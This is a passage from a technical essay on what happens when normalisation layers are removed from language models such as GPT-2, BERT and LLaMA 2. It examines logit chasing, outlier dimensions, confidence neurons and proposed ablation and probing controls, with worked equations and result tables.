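The final LayerNorm has a separate job, because its output goes directly to the word scores (logits), which softmax turns into probabilities. Kanavalau and colleagues studied what happens when it disappears. Their proof that the gradient has no component along the last hidden state $h$ takes one step. With $\varepsilon=0$, multiplying $h$ by any positive $\alpha$ leaves the loss $\ell$ unchanged, so

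$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\ell(\alpha h)\Big|_{\alpha=1}=\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle=0.$$

Without the final layer, the logits are $z=hW$ and the same quantity becomes

$$\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle=\sum_i p_i z_i-z_y,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y$ is the correct token. If the correct token has the highest logit, with a lead of $m$ over the runner-up, this is at most $-(1-p_y)m$. The value is negative, so a small gradient step makes $h$ longer. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth logit chasing.

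A vocabulary of two tokens shows why this happens. If the correct token has a logit of 2 and the other has 0, the correct token's probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. Doubling $h$ doubles the logits, which raises the probability to 98 percent and lowers the loss to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about the text.

The result holds only for tokens that the model predicts correctly. If the other token is correct, doubling $h$ raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02, so training pushes towards a shorter $h$. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the pushes towards a longer and a shorter $h$ cancel on average. The proof therefore doesn't show that logits will grow across a whole text, and the evidence for logit chasing in practice comes from experiments.

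Kanavalau and colleagues ran those experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They trained eight-layer models with 1 to 30 million parameters, six times at each size. Normalisation stayed fully on for the first 5 percent of training. The gate then fell smoothly from 1 to 0, replacing each token's own scale with fixed scaling factors. When they also removed the final normalisation layer, the logits grew rapidly. An extra loss term largely prevented this. It resembles the one used by Baroni and colleagues, but its target size stays fixed once the gate begins to fall. The table shows the final validation losses with this term. The baseline has neither the gate nor the extra term.

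| Parameters | Normalisation kept | Only the final layer kept | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

Removing the normalisation inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Also removing the final normalisation layer raised it only slightly more, though the figure for the 9-million-parameter model excludes one of the six runs, which had an unusually high loss. After Kanavalau and colleagues folded the fixed scaling factors into the neighbouring weights, the 30-million-parameter model that kept only its final normalisation layer generated text up to 18 percent faster than the baseline.

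Logit chasing takes effect only during training, so it cannot explain GPT-2's immediate failure. But an oversized logit can do damage without any training. Shrinking all the logits towards zero moves any model's loss towards that of uniform guessing, which is 10.8 for GPT-2. A loss far above 20 therefore means that the model is confidently wrong, but it doesn't measure how much information the hidden states still contain.

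The final LayerNorm also helps control the model's confidence. Some neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward block write to directions that barely change the ranking of the words. They lengthen the hidden state, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number, which shrinks the logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the original model's loss but had almost no effect on the model without LayerNorm.

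The model without LayerNorm was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread the probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034, from about 0.019 in the original model (the paper prints 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval). Baroni and colleagues think that losing these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. Removing normalisation causes this overconfidence without requiring massive activations, but the effect is much too small to produce the original breakdown.

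### Removing every layer together, but slowly

Kanavalau and colleagues also applied their gate to trained GPT-2 models. They faded out all the chosen LayerNorms together, between steps 25 and 100 in GPT-2 Small and between steps 50 and 700 in GPT-2 XL. The method has no separate constant for the first position. The table gives the difference in OpenWebText loss between each model and a fine-tuned control with LayerNorm, alongside the results of Baroni and colleagues.

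| Model | Frozen layer by layer (Baroni and colleagues) | Faded together, final layer kept | Faded together, no LayerNorm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Large | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.035 | +0.051 |

Changing every layer at the same time therefore doesn't break the model if the change is slow enough, and the first token doesn't need a separate constant. Outliers could still be the cause of the breakage, because each layer still applies some true normalisation while the gate is partly open, which leaves time for training to reduce the first token's norm. Kanavalau and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

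Keeping the final LayerNorm did not always help. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 Large was 0.163 behind its control when it kept the final LayerNorm and only 0.031 behind when it did not. These are single runs, so the difference may not mean much. After suitable fine-tuning, though, the model can evidently control logit size without the final LayerNorm.

Larger outliers could make the method less reliable, because of how it chooses its fixed scale. Before fading begins, it sets a multiplier $c$ to the value that best matches the normalised vectors in squared error. If all the scaling factors equal 1, that value is

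$$c=\frac{\mathbb E[r]}{\mathbb E[r^2]},\qquad r=\mathrm{RMS}(h).$$

The square in the denominator gives large tokens a strong influence on $c$. In a text of 1,024 tokens where all but the first have a scale of 1, $c$ is 0.92 if the first has a scale of 10, as in GPT-2 Medium. The ordinary tokens then end up close to the right size, but the first is about nine times too large. If the first has a scale of 100, which is closer to LLaMA2-7B, $c$ falls to 0.10, making the ordinary tokens ten times too small and leaving the first ten times too large. Training could correct some of this error through the learned scaling factors, but that is untested.

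### A test of the causal claim

No published experiment appears to have tested the fourth step directly. It would require no training. An experimenter would take the original GPT-2, calculate one constant per layer from ordinary tokens, and run the model on the same texts under several conditions:

| Condition | Scale for tokens with massive activations | Scale for all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
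| Intact | their own | their own |
| Everything frozen | constant | constant |
| Outliers restored | their own | constant |
| Only outliers frozen | constant | their own |
| Random control | constant | constant, except for equally many random tokens that keep their own |

GPT-2 suits this test because its massive activations occur only at the first token, which can attend only to itself. If that token keeps its own scale in every layer, its hidden states, keys and values are identical to those in the intact model, whatever happens to later tokens. Any damage that remains in the "outliers restored" condition must come from the other tokens.

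The obvious measure is the share of the lost performance that returns,

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{frozen}}-L_{\text{restored}}}{L_{\text{frozen}}-L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where each $L$ is a loss. This share can mislead when the frozen model's loss is enormous. If the loss goes from 3 to 1,000 with everything frozen and back to 12 with the outliers restored, $R$ is 99 percent, but the restored model is still worse than uniform guessing. If the frozen loss is NaN, $R$ is undefined. The experimenter should therefore report the losses themselves, along with how often the model's top prediction is correct. Running every condition with and without the final LayerNorm would show how much of the damage comes from oversized logits.

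If outliers cause the breakage, the loss should be nearly normal with the outliers restored and large with only the outliers frozen, and the random control should show no improvement. If the model still fails with its outliers restored, differences among ordinary tokens are enough to break it, probably by compounding through the layers. If it fails both with the outliers restored and with only the outliers frozen, GPT-2 has at least two independent ways to break.

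A further version of the test would change the first token's scale gradually, from its own value to the common constant, and leave every other token normalised. The curve would show how large a mismatch GPT-2 tolerates, and whether the roughly tenfold mismatch in the real model exceeds that limit. The test would be less clean in LLaMA2-7B, because massive activations also occur at later tokens. Those later tokens attend to other tokens, so keeping their own scale would not restore their hidden states exactly.

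## Wrong input scale or lost task features

Even if we knew which tokens make GPT-2 fail, we would still not know what kind of failure it is. The intervention may have given the model's blocks inputs unlike any in training while keeping the information the model needs, or it may have deleted some of that information.

A layer's numerical regime is the range of magnitudes and directions of input that its weights learned to handle. A task feature is information in the hidden state that the model uses to solve a task, such as whether a review is positive. Let $h$ be the hidden state that the rest of the model, $f$, normally receives, and $h'$ the one it receives after the intervention. If $h'$ is outside the numerical regime, a fixed correction should repair the model:

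$$L\big(f(c\,h'+b)\big)\approx L\big(f(h)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $c$ a number and $b$ a vector. Both may differ between layers, or between the first token and the rest, but not between texts. If a feature is gone, even the best decoder $g$ that anyone could train does worse on $h'$ than on $h$:

$$\min_g L\big(g(h')\big)>\min_g L\big(g(h)\big).$$

The correction has to be fixed because freezing changes only each token's $\sigma$, so restoring those values token by token would recreate the original model exactly, whatever had gone wrong.

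| Test on the failed model | Inputs outside the numerical regime | Task feature gone |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the usual scale or a missing constant, without training | performance returns | little changes |
| Train a new classifier on the hidden states | finds the label about as well as before | does clearly worse |
| Compare unrelated tasks | all fail together | only tasks that need the feature fail |
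| Make an equally large random change instead | similar damage | much less damage |

Unrelated tasks could also fail together because they all need the same feature, such as word order. Selective damage is therefore more informative than general damage.

Both diagnoses can be right at different depths. The output of a frozen LayerNorm still contains everything the normal output would, so no feature can disappear at that point. But if the first token's attention scores are 22 times too large, the next attention block may give that token nearly all the attention and lose information from the other tokens. A classifier trained on the last layer would then fail to recover a feature, although the original fault was the scale.

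GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have massive activations only at the first token. That token attends only to itself, so its hidden state cannot contain anything about the text that follows. Zeroing these activations can therefore remove a constant that later tokens rely on, but not a feature of those tokens, which rules out one version of the lost-feature diagnosis. Other results for LLaMA 2 also fit the wrong-regime diagnosis, since setting the massive activations to their average values restored its performance and zeroing them reduced its accuracy on question answering to the level of guessing. BERT is harder to diagnose because it reads in both directions and has abnormal values at its outlier dimensions in most tokens.

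### The argument from recovery

Heimersheim acknowledges that GPT-2 doesn't work with frozen scales until it is fine-tuned, but he calls its ability to adjust fairly easily "a good sign". The reasoning is that removing normalisation ruins the model, but a little more training repairs it. That little training could not have taught the model language again, so most of what it had learned must have survived, and the layers must have failed because of their inputs.

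Part of that conclusion doesn't depend on evidence from fine-tuning. Freezing the scale changes no weights, and Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed only 48 of BERT-base's 110 million, so the weights still stored nearly everything the models had learned. It is unclear whether a damaged model still computes its features when it processes a text, and fine-tuning is an awkward way to find out because it changes the model being studied.

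The GPT-2 that recovered was also a different model from the one that failed, because the successful runs removed normalisation gradually. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence about what the broken model's hidden states contained.

The premise that the training was too short to teach the model again holds up better. The schedules of Baroni and colleagues give the following token counts:

| Model | All fine-tuning | Between one removal and the next | After the last removal |
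|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 157 million | 1.0 to 1.6 million | 103 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 259 million | 1.0 to 1.6 million | 162 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 310 million | 2.1 to 3.1 million | 34 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 413 million | 2.1 to 3.1 million | 40 million |

Training even a model the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights normally takes billions of tokens. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as Small and trained on less than half as many tokens after its last removal, yet it finished closer to its control on OpenWebText. Larger models learn more from each token, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but 40 million tokens is very little for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

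The models' results on text outside the fine-tuning data are further evidence against relearning. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned only on OpenWebText, but the models also stayed close to their controls on the filtered Pile, which draws on more varied sources. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught skills that OpenWebText doesn't require. However, the filter weakens this argument by removing the texts that differ most obviously from OpenWebText.

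Even if the model didn't relearn its skills, it could have started reaching the same answers by a different path. Baroni and colleagues examined GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts in which the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. They used attribution patching to estimate how strongly the answer depended on the hidden state at each layer and position. The results were very similar in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the model without LayerNorm. This is a single narrow task, but a model that had rebuilt its abilities from nothing would be unlikely to keep the relevant information in the same places.

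### Controls that would answer the objection

The evidence for BERT is weaker, because Kovaleva and colleagues expected even a BERT with random weights to learn GLUE tasks fairly well. Judging how much this matters requires the random model's score on each task. With its outliers zeroed before fine-tuning, BERT scored 87.2 on sentence similarity. If a random BERT reached 85 after the same four passes through the data, the recovery would be almost no evidence of what had survived, whereas a score of 20 would make relearning a poor explanation.

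For normalisation removal, a GPT-2 trained from random weights on the same 157 million tokens would show how much a model can learn from that data alone. Baroni and colleagues' controls started from the intact model, so they measure only how much fine-tuning helps a model that already works.

An experimenter could also scramble the weights that support one known skill, so that the skill is definitely lost, and record how many tokens the model needs to regain it. If the model needed 200 million tokens to regain that skill but only two million to recover from freezing a LayerNorm, relearning could not explain the second recovery. If both took two million, fast recovery would not be evidence that the task features had survived the freezing.

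A stricter control would train only the LayerNorm scaling factors $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$. GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms with 768 of each, or 38,400 parameters in all, about 0.03 percent of the model. If training only these restored the model's performance, relearning would be an unlikely explanation. A failure would be less informative, because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for all tokens and cannot correct the first token separately.

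Some evidence suggests that correcting the input scale may be enough. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalisation layer, they added a loss term that contains no information about any task, and it largely prevented runaway logits. But the other weights were training at the same time, so this result doesn't establish that correcting the scale is enough on its own.

### Task information in a single coordinate

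The best evidence that outliers can contain task features comes from Rudman and Chen. They fine-tuned eight models on five GLUE tasks with two possible answers each and averaged four runs per task. They then tried to solve each task using only the coordinate with the largest variance in the final layer's sentence vectors. Their rule gave one answer if the value was above a threshold and the other if it was below. They used 500 training sentences to find the coordinate and its mean, then searched for the best threshold within 50 units of that mean.

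The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks for five of the models. The last column uses whichever coordinate worked best.

| Model | Full model | Coordinate with the largest variance | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 81.9 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 87.7 |

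On sentiment, GPT-2's top coordinate scored 91.7 percent, against 91.8 percent for the full model. RoBERTa's scored only 63.9 percent, against 94.4 percent. The single-coordinate scores in the last column may be slightly too high, because the best of several hundred coordinates may have scored well partly by chance. Even so, one coordinate can clearly hold a great deal of task information, and the coordinates that did well usually had high variance.

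That link between variance and accuracy is partly a consequence of fine-tuning. Suppose the two answers are equally common and their average values at some coordinate are $D$ apart. If the variance within each group is $s^2$, the total variance is

$$s^2+\frac{D^2}{4}.$$

Training pushes the two groups apart, so any coordinate that separates them well gains variance. Rudman and Chen call a coordinate an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. By that definition, BERT had 2 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards, counted across all tasks and runs. At least 60 of the 62 were therefore not outliers in the pretrained model, whose outliers Kovaleva and colleagues had identified from its weights.

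This explanation works less well for GPT-2, which had 6 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 8 afterwards, with the same top three. Fine-tuning seems to have put the task information into coordinates that were already large, so not all outliers are constants with no task content.

The results don't show that the models need these coordinates, however, because Rudman and Chen did not zero any of them. Several coordinates can contain the same answer. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, BERT's largest outlier on its own did 23 percent worse than the full model, but its fifth-largest did only 0.6 percent worse. With that much duplication, deleting one coordinate might barely reduce performance.

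The pattern across models also gives little support to the lost-feature diagnosis. Zeroing outlier weights badly damages BERT and RoBERTa, but using only the largest outlier in place of the full model worked poorly in those models. The comparison is rough because the two groups of researchers defined outliers differently and may have studied different coordinates.

These results do not conflict with those for LLaMA 2, whose massive activations vary little between texts. Rudman and Chen selected coordinates by how much they vary, so replacing GPT-2's top coordinate with its average would remove the variation that met their threshold.

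### Damage that depends on the task

BERT's two outlier dimensions seem to matter most for different tasks. Zeroing dimension 308 hurt sentence similarity (STS-B) about ten times as much as grammatical acceptability (CoLA), while zeroing 381 hurt CoLA about five times as much as STS-B. If zeroing only pushed every layer outside the numerical range it works in, we might expect both dimensions to affect the same tasks most.

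STS-B and CoLA may be fragile tasks, which could explain part of the pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that scores on both also fell most in earlier experiments that removed other parts of BERT. Both tasks use correlation coefficients as scores instead of accuracy, so their drops aren't directly comparable with those on other tasks. But general fragility cannot explain why one dimension matters more for STS-B and the other for CoLA.

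The drop on STS-B also can't come merely from the simplest kind of scale error, where a model's answers are uniformly too high or too spread out. Multiplying all the answers by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation coefficient usually used to score STS-B. Zeroing 308 must therefore have changed the model's answers for some sentence pairs relative to others.

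This still doesn't prove that dimension 308 contains a similarity feature. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, so the weights differed as well as the task, and each copy may tolerate errors in some directions better than in others. The results for single dimensions also come from one run per task, and such scores can vary widely.

Zeroing both dimensions together suggests that they don't have neatly separate roles. On sentiment, zeroing each dimension alone lowered the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points, but zeroing both lowered it by 20.8. In six of the eight tasks, the joint loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses. If the dimensions held independent features, the losses would normally roughly add up. The extra damage could mean that BERT tolerates one disturbance but not two, or that both dimensions contain the same feature, so that either can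 stand in for the other. Setting the two dimensions to their average values would help to distinguish these explanations, but Kovaleva and colleagues only set them to zero.

### Confidence neurons

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 also disables a mechanism that no constant can replace. The neurons that shrink the word scores by lengthening the last hidden state, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons, work only if the final LayerNorm divides by each token's own scale. If $n$ is the vector that such a neuron adds to the last hidden state $h$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores, then the scores are approximately

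$$z\approx\frac{hW}{\sigma(h+n)},$$

leaving out the layer's own learned weights and the neuron's direct effect, which is nearly the same for every word. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 0, so that the model gives the first a probability of 88 percent. If the neuron doubles $\sigma$, the scores become 1 and 0 and the probability falls to 73 percent. With the scale frozen, it stays at 88 percent whatever the neuron does.

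To find these neurons, Baroni and colleagues divided the norm of each neuron's output weights by a measure of how unevenly the neuron affects different words. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium had the highest ratios before and after LayerNorm was removed. In the original model, replacing all three neurons' activations with their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only about 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

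This loss of function fits neither diagnosis well. A fixed correction cannot repair it, because the neurons depend on a scale that varies with the text. The damage is selective, as the lost-feature diagnosis predicts, and affects confidence much more than the choice of word. But the neurons' weights still have the same structure, and a new classifier could probably still find their signal in the hidden state. The model has lost the operation that turned this signal into lower confidence, so normalisation was part of its computation here as well as a way of keeping inputs at the right size.

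It is less clear how much the loss matters. GPT-2 Medium's entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is equivalent to going from choosing evenly among about 17 words to choosing among 13. But Baroni and colleagues measured this fall against the original model, so fine-tuning may have caused some of it. The confidence neurons already had a weaker effect in the fine-tuned control.

For GPT-2 XL, they report the control as well:

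| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss equals its average entropy, and a loss higher than the entropy is a sign of overconfidence. Most of the increase in the gap between loss and entropy was already present in the control. The model without LayerNorm had slightly higher entropy than the control, but its calibration error, which measures the distance between confidence and accuracy, was also slightly higher. Comparing it only with the original model would therefore exaggerate how much removing LayerNorm affected GPT-2 XL's confidence.

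The confidence neurons' contribution is clearest in GPT-2 Small. Replacing the top three with their averages in the control model lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. The neurons can therefore account for the difference in entropy between these models, but not for most of the difference in how well they predict text.

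The calibration error printed as 0.0019 for the original GPT-2 Medium is probably a misprint for 0.019, which is the middle of the published confidence interval and close to GPT-2 XL's 0.022. The error after normalisation is removed is 0.034, which is about 1.8 times the original value if that value is 0.019, but about 18 times if it is 0.0019. The printed figure needs checking before anyone uses it, and other researchers can recompute it because the models are public.

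### Controls for an ablation study

**Averages as well as zeros.** In BERT, replacing the outlier values with their averages (mean ablation) requires changing only the weights that Kovaleva and colleagues changed. In each output LayerNorm, set

$$\gamma_i=0,\qquad \beta_i=\mathbb E[h_i],$$

where $h_i$ is the intact layer's output at coordinate $i$. The coordinate then has its usual average for every token. Punctuation and BERT's special markers may have different averages, so the experimenter should check them separately.

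**Random changes of the same size.** Zeroing a coordinate with value $a$ moves the hidden state by a distance $|a|$ and reduces its squared length by $a^2$. Zeroing a random coordinate usually moves it much less, so the harmless random controls in BERT do not show that a larger random change would be harmless too. A matched control is

$$h'=\Big(1-\frac{a^2}{\|h\|^2}\Big)h+w,\qquad \|w\|^2=a^2-\frac{a^4}{\|h\|^2},$$

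where $w$ is a random vector at right angles to $h$. This moves $h$ just as far and shortens it just as much. If one coordinate is 10 and the other 767 have magnitude 1, the control shrinks $h$ by about 12 percent and changes a typical coordinate by a further 0.34.

The formula isn't suitable for massive activations. A value of 1,000 alongside 4,095 values of magnitude 1 makes up 99.6 percent of the squared length, so the control would replace almost the entire hidden state with noise. Moving the large value to another coordinate is a better test, because RMSNorm still divides by almost the same number but the vector points in a different direction. If the model still fails, the scale is not the only cause.

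Losses, norms and classifier accuracy should be reported separately for first tokens, delimiters and ordinary tokens, because an average over 4,096 tokens would hardly change even if the first token's hidden state were completely wrong. Medians should be reported alongside means, since GPT-2 XL's mean loss without LayerNorm depended almost entirely on three texts.

An experimenter can correct a model's input scale without training by giving each layer one scaling constant for first tokens and another for the rest. If the experiment zeroes a large coordinate, keeping each layer's $\sigma$ at its usual average stops the other coordinates from growing. Because this average doesn't depend on the current text, it restores the scale without restoring information about that text.

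A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's hidden states. The experimenter should train one probe on the intact model and test it on the damaged one, then train a second probe on the damaged model. If the first probe fails and the second succeeds, the information is still present in a changed form. If both fail, the information is probably gone, or is encoded in too complex a way for a simple classifier to find. Testing several layers would show whether it was missing from the start or disappeared later. A model with random weights provides a baseline, because even its hidden states contain some information about the words in a sentence.

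A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. For example, the output of GPT-2's confidence neurons can remain in the hidden state even when the model can no longer use it.

### Reading a result

Suppose someone runs these controls on a BERT fine-tuned for sentiment and gets the following accuracies. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy |
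|---|---|
| Intact model | 92% |
| Outliers zeroed | 71% |
| Outliers zeroed, $\sigma$ kept at its usual average | 75% |
| Outliers set to their averages | 88% |
| Random change of matched size | 80% |
| Old probe on the zeroed model | 72% |
| New probe on the zeroed model | 90% |
| New probe on a BERT with random weights | 78% |

Zeroing the outlier values lowers performance by 21 points, and replacing them with their averages restores 17 of those points. Most of the damage therefore comes from removing a constant, and only about 4 points depend on how the values vary between sentences. The old probe fails, but the new one reaches 90 percent, well above the random model's 78, so nearly all the sentiment information is still present in a changed form. Inputs outside the usual numerical range would therefore be a better diagnosis than lost task features.

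"Wrong scale" would still be an inaccurate summary. Keeping $\sigma$ at its usual value restores only 4 points, so most of the missing constant's effect must come from elsewhere, such as the blocks that use the coordinate directly. The matched random change lowers the score by 12 points, so BERT would be sensitive to any disturbance of that size, but zeroing the outliers would do more damage than size alone explains.

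If averages restored accuracy only to 73 percent and the new probe reached 76 percent, the results would instead support the loss of a task feature. The constant would hardly matter, and the probe would recover no more about sentiment from the zeroed model's hidden states than from those of a random model.
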